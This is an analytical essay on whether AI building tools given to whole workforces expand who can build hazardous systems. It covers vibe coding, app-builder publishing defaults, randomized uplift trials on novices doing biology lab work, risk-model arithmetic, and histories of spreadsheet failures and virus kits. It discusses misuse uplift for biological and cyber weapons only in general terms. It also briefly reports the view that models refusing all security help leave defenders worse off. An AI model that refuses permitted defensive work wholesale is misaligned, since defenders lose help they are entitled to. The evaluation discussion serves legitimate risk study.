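# Does Giving a Whole Workforce AI Building Tools Change Who Can Build Hazardous Systems?

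## AI building tools and the argument that they widen the circle of dangerous builders

AI prototyping means producing working software or a technical design by describing it to an AI system in ordinary language, then asking for changes until the result is good enough. Employers now give these tools to staff who never trained as programmers or engineers. This has raised the worry that some of them can build things that seriously hurt others, which they could not have done a few years ago.

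The tools differ in how much they leave to the user. With a chatbot that writes code, the user has to copy the code out and know where to put it and how to run it. An app builder such as Lovable, Replit or Bolt writes the program in a browser window, shows it running, and then hosts it on the company's own computers at an address other people can visit. A coding agent is an AI system that writes, runs and corrects code over many steps with little supervision. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) describe how this works in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, a study of how cybercriminals have taken up AI. Developers tune a model to write commands, such as one to read or change a file, alongside its usual code. Ordinary software carries out the commands and gives the model the information for its next step, and the process repeats.

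Some tools also turn a description of a physical object, such as a bracket or a casing, into a drawing or a 3D model file. Somebody still has to find the material, make the part and see whether it holds, whereas with software the output is already the finished product.

People often call building with these tools "vibe coding", but they mean different things by it. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and very experienced programmer, coined the phrase in February 2025 for weekend projects in which he accepted every change unread and pasted error messages back in without comment. Within weeks, the programmer Simon Willison tried to keep the phrase to that sense in *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)* (2025), but people still use it more broadly. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha et al., 2026) applies it both to professionals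 who direct coding agents and to non-programmers on Bolt and Replit. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) reviews 266 sources and gives two definitions. Under the minimum definition, a person only has to steer a language model in plain words while it writes and revises the code. Under the strict one, the person also mostly skips reading the code and judges it by how it behaves. The strict sense, building software through AI prompts without reading or understanding the code, is the useful one for questions of danger, because someone who reads and understands the code is already a programmer, even if an AI wrote it.

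Long before chatbots, employees outside the software profession who built applications for work were called "citizen developers". OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common security failings, credits the consultancy Gartner with introducing the term in 2009. Most citizen developers used low-code and no-code platforms, which let them assemble an application from visual parts (forms, buttons, ready-made links to a database) with little or no programming. *Vibe coding for clinicians* (2026), a guide for medical staff without technical training, treats prompting as the next step. It is a fairly big step, because a no-code platform offers only the parts its maker included, while a model that writes code can attempt whatever the user can describe.

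### From a request to a public web address

For example, a clerk might work in an office where everyone books the eight meeting rooms in a shared paper diary. She opens an app builder and types a paragraph saying that staff pick a room and an hour, two people can't have the same slot, and the office manager gets a list every Monday.

A few years ago, an analyst would have read that paragraph and come back with questions, such as whether people can cancel and what happens when two of them press the button at the same moment. The app builder may raise these points or may guess. A database designer would then have worked out how to store rooms, people and times, a programmer would have written the screens and the rules, and someone who understood logins would have dealt with passwords. The app builder now does all of this from the clerk's prompt, using the database, login system and file storage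 it supplies. Finally, a system administrator would have set up a server, a web address and the certificate that puts a padlock in the browser. Lovable does this for its customers and tells them there is nothing to configure.

The remaining roles are the tester, who tries to break the app, and the person in the IT department who approves its release. According to Lovable's guide, publishing takes two clicks, and a quick security scan runs when the publishing window opens. The scan covers, among other things, the rules on who can read the database. By default, its findings don't block publishing. If the scan finds a critical problem, the clerk sees a short list of problems and a button marked "Publish anyway". Anyone with the link can then open the app unless she changes the audience. Firms on Lovable's Enterprise plan can require an administrator's approval first, and their new workspaces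 block publishing by default while critical findings remain. Replit also lets the builder make an app public or limit it to a workspace, invited people or people with a password. The tool therefore does the work of the designer, the programmer and the administrator, and turns the tester's and the approver's jobs into settings.

*Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (Mancas and Mancas, 2026) describes how one of its authors, a Romanian primary-school teacher with no background in software, asked Google's tool for an app to manage school trips. The tool generated the app in about 7 minutes, and publishing it took about 3 more. Her co-author, a database specialist, needed about four hours to build a comparable application himself. They then spent more than 24 hours testing the generated app. It correctly refused to put a child on another class's trip. It also blocked birth dates before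 2013 when the user picked them from the calendar, but accepted any date the user typed in. The testers were able to move a monastery visit to the year 1. The teacher had asked for a Microsoft Access database but got a web app that looked like one, along with a summary stating that it met every requirement.

Mancas and Mancas conclude that almost anybody can do this, but one case is weak evidence for such a broad claim. The teacher was a skilled Access user, had finished an online AI course, and had help from a specialist, who added four technical requirements to her description to prevent serious bugs. The clerk has none of these advantages, and although she would get the 7 minutes, she would probably skip the 24 hours.

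The clerk may not even need to look for an app builder. Microsoft (2025) announced one inside its office software for "employees across the organization", starting with customers in an early-access programme, and promised that they could share an app by link, as they do a document. In VentureBeat's *Microsoft's Copilot can now build apps and automate your job*, Charles Lamanna, the executive in charge, said of ordinary employees that "part of the job will be to build and create these things." A notice to administrators from Microsoft (2026) describes a newer version, still in preview, that is on by default for eligible staff. Users sign in with their company account, company policy limits whom they can share with, and administrators can see every published app. The clerk will find it harder to expose her bookings to the whole internet there than with a public app builder at its default settings.

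### Three kinds of hazard

A hazardous system is software, a device or a biological product that can seriously harm others, whether or not its maker intends harm. A booking app poses very little of this risk. People who worry about "dangerous builders" tend to treat three different kinds of people as one group.

Some systems are built to do harm, such as a program that locks a hospital's files until it pays, a weapon, or a cultured pathogen. Their makers want the damage, so the obstacles are a lack of skill or materials and the fear of getting caught.

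Other systems harm people because their makers did not know better. Suppose the booking app also stores visitors' names and phone numbers, and strangers can read them. The clerk has then harmed those visitors unintentionally and may never find out. In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like*, Willison (2026) accepts vibe coding for personal tools whose bugs hurt only their maker, but calls it "grossly irresponsible" for software that other people use. OWASP attributes this sort of harm to what it calls blind trust, the habit of accepting whatever a platform produces without checking it, and tells security teams to assume that citizen developers have the habit. Experienced engineers can have it too. Willison, a software engineer for 25 years, admits in the same post that he no longer reads every line his agents write, even for software he puts into real use.

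Other tools help both attackers and defenders. A program that searches software for weaknesses can help owners fix them or intruders exploit them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of Big Sleep, a Google AI agent that found a critical flaw in a widely used database engine. That finding went to people who wanted to fix the flaw, but the tool itself doesn't determine who learns of the flaws it finds. The report also warns that models that refuse all requests for this kind of help leave defenders worse off.

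### The argument in five premises

Dario Amodei gives the fullest statement of this worry in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay. Amodei runs Anthropic, which sells some of the most capable AI models. He starts from the idea that mass destruction requires both motive and ability, which one person seldom has. Someone able to release a plague is probably a trained biologist with a promising career and a lot to lose, while disturbed loners who want to kill strangers mostly don't know how. He expects that AI "will break the correlation between ability and motive" by giving the loner the biologist's skill.

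Amodei takes this argument from the computer scientist Bill Joy, who in 2000 expected genetics, nanotechnology and robotics to have much the same effect. Yet a quarter of a century later, the attackers Amodei lists are still skilled people: a mathematician who posted bombs, a biodefence researcher, and a sect able to obtain nerve gas. That record fits the view that a lack of skill stopped other people, but it fits about as well with the view that hardly anyone wants to do such things.

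His essay is about everybody with access to a strong model and has nothing in particular to do with payrolls. Applied to a workforce, the argument needs an extra step, and it runs like this:

1. Building hazardous systems took skills that few people had.
2. AI gives those skills to people who lack them.
3. A workforce roll-out reaches people who would not otherwise have the tools.
4. Some of them will build something harmful, on purpose or by mistake.
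5. Restricting access prevents more harm than it costs.

If all five hold, employers or governments should limit who gets the tools. Each premise needs its own kind of evidence.

The first question is who built the harmful things of the past and how much they had to know. The answer may vary a great deal by field. Hughes and colleagues describe an underground market in which most offenders use scripts written by others or rent the whole attack as a service. Where buyers could already do this, lack of skill had stopped being much of a barrier before AI arrived.

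To test the second premise, researchers can give some people an AI system, leave others with the web and whatever else they normally use, and compare what each group achieves. They call the difference uplift. Amodei reports that by mid-2025 Anthropic's own measurements pointed to substantial uplift in several areas relevant to biological weapons, "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success". Other evidence comes from what untrained people do with the tools on their own. Hughes and colleagues searched a collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. They found that low-skilled offenders got little out of vibe coding compared with ready-made scripts, and that most of the benefit went to people who already had skills. These findings don't really conflict, since they concern different fields and different sorts of people, and forum posts about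 AI quickly become outdated. But the second finding raises a possibility that the premise leaves out, which is that the tools are mainly what Willison calls "amplifiers of existing experience". In that case, the number of dangerous builders would hardly grow, but each of them would get more done.

Whether a roll-out reaches anyone new depends on what the same employees could get for themselves. Lovable lets people publish an app for free, and anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's supervision. If an employee could already use an equivalent tool at home, the roll-out does not "reach" them in the sense that premise 3 requires. Prices, licences and adoption surveys are relevant here, as are any differences in the workplace version, such as a connection to company data or the loss of privacy from the IT department.

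Premise 4 combines two claims, one about accidental harm and one about deliberate harm. Accidental harm needs no motive, and with enough untrained builders some of it is close to certain, so the useful evidence is counts of exposed applications and of the people they hurt. Deliberate harm requires someone who wants to cause it, and the evidence for that comes from crime records and AI companies' reports of misuse. Amodei thinks the best objection to his own case is that a disturbed person may lack the patience for months of work, even with an AI guiding every step, and may not want a weapon that could infect its user. He accepts this but calls it flimsy protection, because a rare motive "only has to materialize once". Combining the probability of a leaky booking app with the death toll of a plague shows neither that a catastrophe is likely nor that booking apps are deadly.

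Assessing the last premise requires figures for both the harm that earlier restrictions prevented and the useful work and defences that people would otherwise have produced. Willison would count millions of people automating their own tedious tasks as a large good. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that overly broad restrictions slow the spread of defensive tools, and that attackers can switch to open-weight models offline, where no company can monitor them. Developers also cannot recall an open-weight model after releasing it. The report describes estimating marginal risk, which is the danger a release adds to that already posed by existing models and other technologies, as one approach. It cautions, though, that a series of acceptable additions can still add up to a large risk.

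"Restricting access" also covers measures ranging from denying a whole workforce the tool to requiring an administrator's approval before a clerk's app goes public. Someone could accept the first four premises and still want the clerk to have the app builder, or reject the second premise and still want to block the publication of apps with critical scan findings.

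## What it takes to be able to build something harmful

A person needs more than skill to hurt others with something they build. They need a motive, know-how, tools, and either materials (for a weapon) or access to a target (for an attack on a computer system). They also have to persist through failures and avoid discovery until they finish. If any of these is missing, the harm doesn't happen.

A person needs both know-how and materials to build something harmful, so the odds of having each multiply. Suppose half of the people who want to do some harmful thing know how to, and one in ten can get the materials, whether or not they have the know-how. Then 5% can do it. If AI taught everybody the know-how, the figure would rise to 10%. If nobody could get the materials, teaching the know-how would make no difference. But where know-how is the only thing missing, supplying it removes the whole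 obstacle. The same AI system can therefore matter a lot for attacks on badly protected websites, which require little beyond know-how and a laptop, and hardly at all for nuclear bombs, because even someone with flawless instructions would still need plutonium.

AI may also affect several conditions at once. If a tool does in an afternoon what used to take three months, its user needs much less persistence. But someone who discusses a planned crime with a company's chatbot leaves a record that the company may be able to read, which makes discovery more likely.

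Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, turn this kind of chain into a calculation. They multiply the number of people carrying out a type of attack, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance of completing all the necessary steps, and the damage from each success. They estimate each factor without AI and then with it. Most of the estimates come from experts' judgement because there is little data on harm from AI.

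The first two factors separate two effects that people often confuse. New entrants are people who can build a hazard with AI but could not have done so without it. Amplification means that people who could already build one do so faster, more often or on a larger scale. A companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), measures volume uplift, which is the number of attackers times the attempts per attacker with AI, divided by the same product without AI. Volume uplift is 4 if ten attackers go from one attack a year to four, and also if the number of attackers rises from ten to forty and each makes one attack a year. The harm may be the same in both cases, but only the increase in attackers is evidence that AI has changed who can build hazardous systems.

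### A worked example

In a hypothetical example with figures not drawn from data, a company gives an AI building tool to all of its 100,000 employees. If 1 employee in 10,000 has a harmful motive, the company has 10 such people. If 2% of such people could build the harmful thing without AI, the expected number of builders is 0.2. If AI raises that share to 20%, the expected number is 2, and the chance that the company has at least one builder rises from about 18% to about 89%.

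Now suppose that ready-made kits already let 15% succeed. The expected number now rises only from 1.5 to 2, even though the AI tool is as good as before, because most of the people it could have helped already had a kit. Kits and hired services are both substitutes, meaning other routes to the same harmful result.

Finally, add a materials step that 1 person in 100 gets past, and assume that neither AI nor the kits help with it.

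| Situation | Expected builders without AI | Expected builders with AI | Ratio | Extra builders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Know-how is the only obstacle | 0.2 | 2 | 10 | 1.8 |
| Kits already let 15% succeed | 1.5 | 2 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| No kits, materials step | 0.002 | 0.02 | 10 | 0.018 |
| Kits and materials step | 0.015 | 0.02 | 1.3 | 0.005 |

The ratio is the relative uplift, and the number of extra builders is the absolute uplift. When there are no kits, AI makes success ten times as likely with or without the materials step. That tenfold increase adds nearly two builders in this company without the step, but one for every 55 companies of the same size with it. Amodei's "doubling or tripling" is also a relative figure, so nobody can convert it into a number of people without knowing the starting point.

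Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, nevertheless recommend the ratio as the main measure because it lets researchers compare tasks that are scored differently. The ratio becomes infinite for new entrants, who can do the task only with AI. They treat an infinite ratio as a "novel-capability flag" that calls for the closest scrutiny. The flag needs careful handling, though, because a group that scores zero without AI may still have some ability. If five people each have a 2% chance of success, all five will fail about nine times in ten.

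The figures in the example depend heavily on the guess about motive. Plenty of people might want to read a colleague's salary, but hardly anybody wants to start an epidemic. If 1 in a million people had the motive, the company would contain 0.1 such people, and every figure in the table except the ratios would shrink a hundredfold. Accidental harm requires no motive, so all 100,000 employees would stay in the calculation.

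### Whether motive and skill go together

The example also assumes people with a harmful motive are as skilled as anyone else. Amodei thinks they are less skilled, since people with the training have careers to lose. If so, fewer than 2% of them could succeed today, and AI would add more people to that group than the table shows. If they are more skilled than average, more than 2% could already succeed, and AI would add fewer.

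In *Why are there so many Engineers among Islamic Radicals?*, Gambetta and Hertog (2009) compiled a list of 404 members of violent Islamist groups in the Muslim world. Of the 178 whose university subject they could establish, 78 (44%) had studied engineering, compared with about 18% of male students in the countries concerned. The odds that a member had studied engineering were therefore roughly three and a half times those for male students. Engineers were also overrepresented in a smaller sample of extremists in Western countries, making up 13 of 22 people.

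If the ten employees in the example were three and a half times as likely as their colleagues to have the necessary skill, 7% of them could succeed without AI. AI would then raise the expected number of builders from 0.7 to 2, an increase of 1.3 instead of 1.8, but the company would have been more dangerous even without AI.

But an engineering degree is a poor measure of the ability to build a weapon. Gambetta and Hertog rejected the idea that the groups recruited engineers for their technical skills, because they found no evidence of it and most of the attacks used fairly simple technology. In an interview with Good Authority, a political science site, they added that engineers were no more likely than other graduates to fill technical roles, and that a former soldier or car mechanic would probably make bombs just as well. They explain the engineers' presence in the groups by a combination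 of personality, such as a liking for order and clear answers, and the frustration of ambitious graduates who couldn't find the careers they expected.

Two exceptions fit this explanation. In Saudi Arabia, where engineers had good job prospects, only 2 of 20 militants with a known university background were engineers. Violent far-left groups outside the Islamic world had almost no engineers, even where most of their members were highly educated.

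Although the Saudi figure is small, it gives Amodei some support, because it suggests that people with good prospects tend to stay away from violence. The rest of the data count against any general rule that technically trained people don't become killers. The data provide little evidence about biologists, who matter most to his argument, because only 7 of the 178 had studied a science other than medicine. It's also unclear why the attacks were simple. These groups may not have needed more know-how, or they may have lacked the know-how for anything worse. The sign of the correlation probably varies with the ideology and the job market, so independence is a reasonable default only for a rough calculation.

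### Easy weapons and well-meaning mistakes

Two arguments from philosophy suggest that a larger number of capable people is dangerous in itself, almost regardless of who they are.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom imagines a world where anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a few common household materials. A real one needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. In the imagined world, governments might try to suppress the physics or confiscate the materials, but researchers would leak or rediscover the physics, and some people would have hidden a supply of the materials. Bostrom argues that most people would never use such a bomb, but that in any large population a few would, out of hatred, delusion, greed or curiosity. He calls those willing to destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly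 themselves the "apocalyptic residual". This group isn't purely hypothetical, since Aum Shinrikyo, the sect behind the nerve gas attack in Tokyo, and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons.

His hypothesis is that at some level of technology, civilisation becomes extremely likely to be devastated unless states acquire extraordinary powers of policing or global coordination. He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. The more destructive a weapon is, the harder it can be to make and still threaten civilisation. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. But if the same five people could make a pathogen that killed billions from a single release, one success would be enough to devastate civilisation.

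In the thought experiment, everybody has the know-how, tools and materials, so motive is nearly the only condition left. This is its main limitation as an argument about AI, which mostly supplies know-how. Even if an AI system could teach anybody nuclear physics, plutonium would be just as hard to get.

The economist Robin Hanson makes a different objection in a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He has yet to see a data series showing that small groups can do more and more damage through guns, germs, hacking or other means, though many people believe they can. He also worries that planning around very unlikely extremes makes for bad policy. The missing data is a good reply to anyone who thinks the trend is already under way, but a weaker reply to Bostrom, who is asking about an invention that may not exist yet and regards his hypothesis as an open question.

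This argument applies much more to tools the public can use than to tools one employer gives its staff. If one person in a million has the motive, that is about 8,000 people worldwide, but there is only about a one-in-ten chance that a company of 100,000 employs one of them.

The other argument needs no bad motive at all. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of people who all want the best for everyone. Each of them could take some step alone, and each has to judge whether it would do good or harm. If it would in fact do harm, and each person has a probability p of wrongly thinking otherwise, the probability that at least one of N people goes ahead is:

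P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose the harm is as large as the typical error in people's estimates of it. If the errors are normally distributed, each person has about a 16% chance of wrongly judging that there is no harm. The chance that somebody acts is then about 50% in a group of four and about 97% in a group of twenty. The most optimistic member ends up deciding for everybody. One historical example is Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a few rabbits in Australia in 1859 because he thought they could do little harm, when many others could have done the same and hadn't.

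An AI roll-out can increase the number of people who are able to build something harmful. Suppose only two people in the IT department used to be able to put a customer database behind a public web page, and now two hundred employees can. If just one of them wrongly thinks this is fine and does it, they could expose the customers' data, even if the other 199 would have known better.

The formula assumes that people's errors are independent. Employees who rely on the same app builder, with the same default settings and security scan, will tend to make the same mistakes. The risk then grows more slowly with each extra person, but when the tool leads one employee to make a mistake, many others may make it too.

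Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position should hold back unless the group, or an institution with authority over the matter, would agree. They also raise the best-known objection, that history doesn't clearly support this advice. Much progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries disapproved. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote among the people with access to them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession to reject the case against acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues answer the objection by saying that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies had other strong pressures towards conformity, which the curse may have usefully offset.

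For workplace software, it seems more useful to ask whether somebody can undo the mistake. Bostrom and colleagues note that the problem is milder when the mistake is reversible. An administrator can take down a bad booking app in a minute, but nobody can get back customer records that strangers have already copied.

### How an uplift trial works

None of these arguments can establish how much AI adds to a person's ability, which takes an experiment to measure. Ideally, researchers would measure this uplift by comparing how the same person does a task with and without AI, but the person would already have experience with the task on the second attempt.

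Researchers compare groups of people and randomly assign who gets the AI. On average, the groups will match in intelligence, patience, prior knowledge and everything else, including things nobody thought to measure. If the AI group does better, the cause is either the AI or chance, and researchers can use statistics to judge how plausible chance is as an explanation. Without random assignment, the keenest people might choose the AI, and their keenness might explain the result.

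*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) followed this plan with 153 novices. The study assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone, for eight weeks in a real laboratory. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

The comparison group needs the internet because a would-be attacker has it too, and without it the AI would be credited with everything a search engine can find. Vaccaro and colleagues would add a condition in which the AI does the task alone, to show whether the human contributes anything. Keeping AI away from the comparison group is getting harder. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting AI safety evaluations, points out that search engines now include AI and that participants can use a chatbot at home in the evening. Both would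 usually make the AI's effect look smaller than it is. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the participants' devices and on the network, but 4 of the 76 people in the internet group still reported occasional use. The researchers also barred everyone from asking other people for help, online or by message. This may have made the AI's effect look larger than it is, since a real novice without AI could post a question on a forum.

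A study whose comparison group has only internet access can't show what an employer's roll-out adds beyond the AI that staff can buy for themselves. The comparison group would need that AI too.

The choice of participants also limits the conclusions. Hong and colleagues admitted only people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. This is a sensible way to study new entrants, but the trial did not test how much AI adds to what experts can do. The result also depends on how well people use the AI. One of the trial's authors, writing for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although pictures might have helped them work out what had gone wrong. A determined attacker might learn faster than a student paid by the hour, or give up sooner.

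Researchers also need a safe task that resembles the dangerous one and is neither too easy nor too hard. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory with ten employees who had never done such work. Three of the five without AI finished the task within two attempts, which left little room for AI to improve the success rate. If nearly everyone in the comparison group can do a task, the trial will show no uplift even if AI helps greatly with harder ones. The trial will also show none if the task is so hard that almost nobody in either group succeeds.

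Most trials also test only part of the chain. Hong and colleagues supplied a fully equipped laboratory and left out obtaining materials. They could therefore measure know-how and tacit knowledge (the practical skill that people learn by doing and written instructions do not convey), but not whether a novice would have got as far as a laboratory.

A trial also needs enough statistical power, the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Suppose AI raises success tenfold, from 2% to 20%, as in the worked example, and a trial has five people in each group. In about 30% of such trials, nobody in either group would succeed. Fewer than 1% would find a difference that is statistically significant by the usual test.

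Some studies do have samples of this size. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares studies of AI help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, lists one laboratory trial with 8 participants. Uplift studies on all subjects are typically larger. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers about their uplift studies and found a median of 110 participants per study.

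Even 153 participants can be too few. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, which would have given them a 90% chance of detecting the difference. But far fewer people succeeded than they expected, and they later calculated that they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Their finding of no significant difference on the main outcome is therefore weak evidence that AI had no effect. The trial is better evidence against a huge effect, because a later analysis that pooled all the tasks suggested that an average uplift above about 2.6 times was unlikely.

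Vaccaro and colleagues think that failing to find a difference isn't enough to support a claim of safety. They recommend an equivalence test, in which researchers decide beforehand how much uplift would be worrying and then check whether the data rule it out. They also want trials large enough to have 95% power, because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) puts more weight on avoiding false alarms, with a threshold for new claims ten times stricter than the usual one. That makes sense for a claim that AI boosts office productivity, but for a claim about weapons it would mean missing more real effects unless the trials became much larger.

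Larger trials take long enough that newer models can come out before they finish. According to the METR post, preparing and running the Hong trial took a team of four over a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was under way. Its participants used models from the summer of 2025, which are well behind what an employer can give its staff now.

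## Earlier tools that let untrained people build: spreadsheets, no-code and attack kits

The argument's first premise is the historical claim that few people had the skills to build hazardous systems. Over more than forty years, software tools for office workers and for criminals have removed the need for one skill after another.

### Programming without programmers

In 1982, the computer consultant James Martin published *Application Development Without Programmers*. Companies often waited years for their data-processing departments to write a program, and Martin thought hiring more programmers would never clear the backlog. He wanted office staff to build many applications themselves, with tools that turned short instructions into reports, database searches and data-entry screens. Burnett and Scaffidi make a similar case for such tools in *End-User Development*. They argue that professional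 developers know too little about each customer's trade, and work too slowly, to keep up with tasks that can change from day to day.

VisiCalc, the first popular spreadsheet for personal computers, went on sale in 1979. It let an accountant build a working financial model without knowing a programming language. Desktop databases such as Microsoft Access, released in 1992, did something similar for storing and searching records. Macros, small programs inside an office document, let people automate repetitive work, often by recording themselves doing it once. In the 2010s, low-code platforms added web pages, logins and ready-made connections to a company's other systems.

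Many people used these tools. *The "55M End-User Programmers" Estimate Revisited* (Scaffidi, Shaw and Myers, 2005) projected that American workplaces would have 90 million computer users in 2012. Of these, more than 55 million would use spreadsheets or databases, and more than 13 million would describe themselves as programmers. Official projections put the number of professional programmers below 3 million. The 55 million are only potential programmers, since many people use a spreadsheet just to keep a list. But the 13 million figure still implies that around 10 million people would describe themselves as programmers without programming for a living.

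*End User Software Engineering*, a survey of research on these builders, distinguishes them from professionals by their goals. A professional is paid to deliver and maintain software, while a secretary or an accountant writes a program to get some other job done. Few of these builders would have thought that a spreadsheet needed testing.

### How often spreadsheets are wrong

Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, collected 14 laboratory studies in which 967 people built spreadsheets alone. On average, they got 3.9% of the cells wrong. When cells feed into one another, the chance of at least one error rises with the number of cells in the chain, following the same formula as the unilateralist's curse, with cells in place of people.

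At an error rate of 3.9% per cell, a result that depends on 25 cells has a 63% chance of containing an error, and one that depends on 100 cells has a 98% chance. Even at a tenth of that rate, the chance for 100 cells would be about 32%. These calculations assume that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them. Large spreadsheets are common. Panko cites a study of 9,120 spreadsheets from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, which contained more than 20 million cells with formulas.

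The builders' lack of training is probably not the main cause of these errors, because professional programmers do only slightly better. In four large collections of industry data, programmers made errors in 1.9% to 3.7% of lines of code. The comparison is rough, since a line of code isn't equivalent to a spreadsheet cell. Still, Panko reports that beginners typically make at most about twice as many errors as experienced people, and that experience beyond the first six months or so hardly helps.

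Professionals do differ in how they check the work. One person reading through code finds only 20% to 40% of the errors, so software firms that inspect code do it in teams. People who inspected spreadsheets in experiments found 60% on average, but they missed the harder errors far more often. In one experiment with experienced spreadsheet developers, seven of the 14 errors were each caught by fewer than 40% of participants. Panko also finds that builders are very confident in their spreadsheets, and he thinks this is because they remember the errors they fixed and don't know how many are left. So when companies let staff build without programmers, the bigger loss was probably the programmers' routine of checking one another's work.

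Panko combines inspections of 85 spreadsheets in real use, most done by commercial auditing firms, which found errors in 94%. This figure probably overstates the problem for spreadsheets in general, because people rarely pay auditors to spend days on trivial ones. Another review, covering a dozen studies, put the average at 46%, but inspectors miss errors, so the true share may be higher. *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors* also warns against applying laboratory error rates to working spreadsheets, because the conditions differ.

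Even on the lower figure, nearly half of the spreadsheets that businesses have relied on for decades contain mistakes, yet most of those businesses survived. Many of the mistakes must be small. Builders catch others because they know the subject. For example, an accountant will notice a profit that is ten times too high even if she can't find the bad formula. Knowing the subject helps much less when a mistake lets strangers read a database, because the app looks the same to its builder either way. Low-code platforms made such mistakes more likely by putting employees' work on the web, as the 2021 exposure of records through Microsoft's Power Apps showed. OWASP originally wrote its list of citizen developers' security risks for low-code and no-code platforms, and has since expanded it to cover AI-assisted coding and AI agents.

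### The London Whale and the lost COVID-19 cases

Two spreadsheet failures became famous because of what depended on them.

In 2012, JPMorgan lost about $6.2 billion on credit market bets made by a trader the press called the London Whale. The bank's investment office had just adopted a new model of value at risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio might lose on a bad day. According to the bank's own investigation, published in January 2013, the model ran on a series of spreadsheets, and staff had to copy and paste data between them by hand. One formula mistakenly divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average. Because the sum is twice the average, this probably made prices look half as changeable as they were, and so made the bets look safer. The investigators couldn't say by how much. The traders chose the bets and might have kept making them with a correct formula, so it is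 unclear how much of the loss the error caused.

The other failure came in England in the autumn of 2020, when Public Health England was collecting positive COVID-19 tests from laboratories and passing them to contact tracers. The agency's *PHE statement on delayed reporting of COVID-19 cases* (2020) announced that 15,841 cases from 25 September to 2 October were missing from the daily figures. The BBC's *Excel* (2020) reported that the agency's developers had moved the results through an old type of Excel file with room for about 65,000 rows. Each test took up several rows, so a file was full at about 1,400 cases and any further cases were left out. The government denied that the old format was to blame, but agreed that some files had exceeded their size limit. The patients all got their results as normal, but the people they had met learned late that they had been exposed.

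Researchers disagree about how much harm this did. Fetzer and Graeber's *Non-Technical Summary* (2021) compares areas of England that happened to lose many cases with similar areas that lost few. Infections and deaths rose faster in the first group, and the study's most conservative estimate is more than 125,000 extra infections and 1,500 extra deaths. *Evaluating the impact on health outcomes of an event that resulted in a delay* (Findlater, Pierotti and colleagues, 2023) instead compares individual cases, using 15,285 delayed cases matched to official records and 43,742 cases from the same days that went through normally. Tracing took about three days longer in the delayed group. Among contacts of contacts who lived in other households, 7.9% caught the virus in the delayed group and 5.9% in the other. But there was no clear difference in hospital admissions or deaths.

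The second study seems the better guide to what happened to the people it covered. It found only ten deaths among the roughly 34,000 direct contacts in the delayed group, a slightly lower rate than in the comparison group. If the true toll were near 1,500, nearly all of it would have to come from people whom nobody named as a contact, or from infections several steps later. Findlater and colleagues concede that they would have missed such people, and that their study may have been too small to detect a slight difference in deaths. The estimate by area includes everyone, but the epidemic was then growing at different speeds in different regions, so it is easier to mistake a regional surge for an effect of the lost files.

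In both failures, skilled people used an office tool for a job that called for tested software. A mathematician built JPMorgan's model, although he had never built a value-at-risk model before, and the BBC attributes the COVID-19 files to developers. The two cases are therefore good evidence that a tool without built-in checks can cause serious harm once an important decision depends on it, but they give little reason to think the danger comes from a lack of skill. For accidental harm, the first premise has been false since at least the 1980s, because anyone who kept an important spreadsheet could already cause such harm.

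### From skilled hobbyists to hired attacks

Building tools for cybercrime once took skill. Hughes and colleagues describe the cybercrime of the 1980s and early 1990s as the work of a tiny number of fairly skilled people who built their own tools and caused a lot of disruption with each attack. Later tools removed the need for one skill after another.

Virus construction kits, such as the Virus Creation Laboratory of 1992, let people make viruses without knowing the low-level programming languages that virus writers then used. The best-known product of such a kit is the Anna Kournikova worm of February 2001. Jan de Wit, a 20-year-old in the Dutch town of Sneek, made it in a few hours with a toolkit by an Argentine programmer. It was an email worm, a program that spreads by sending copies of itself, and it posed as a photograph of the tennis player and spread around the world in a day. Graham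 Cluley's *Memories of the Anna Kournikova worm* describes de Wit's knowledge of programming as very limited, so he is one of the clearest historical cases of a new entrant.

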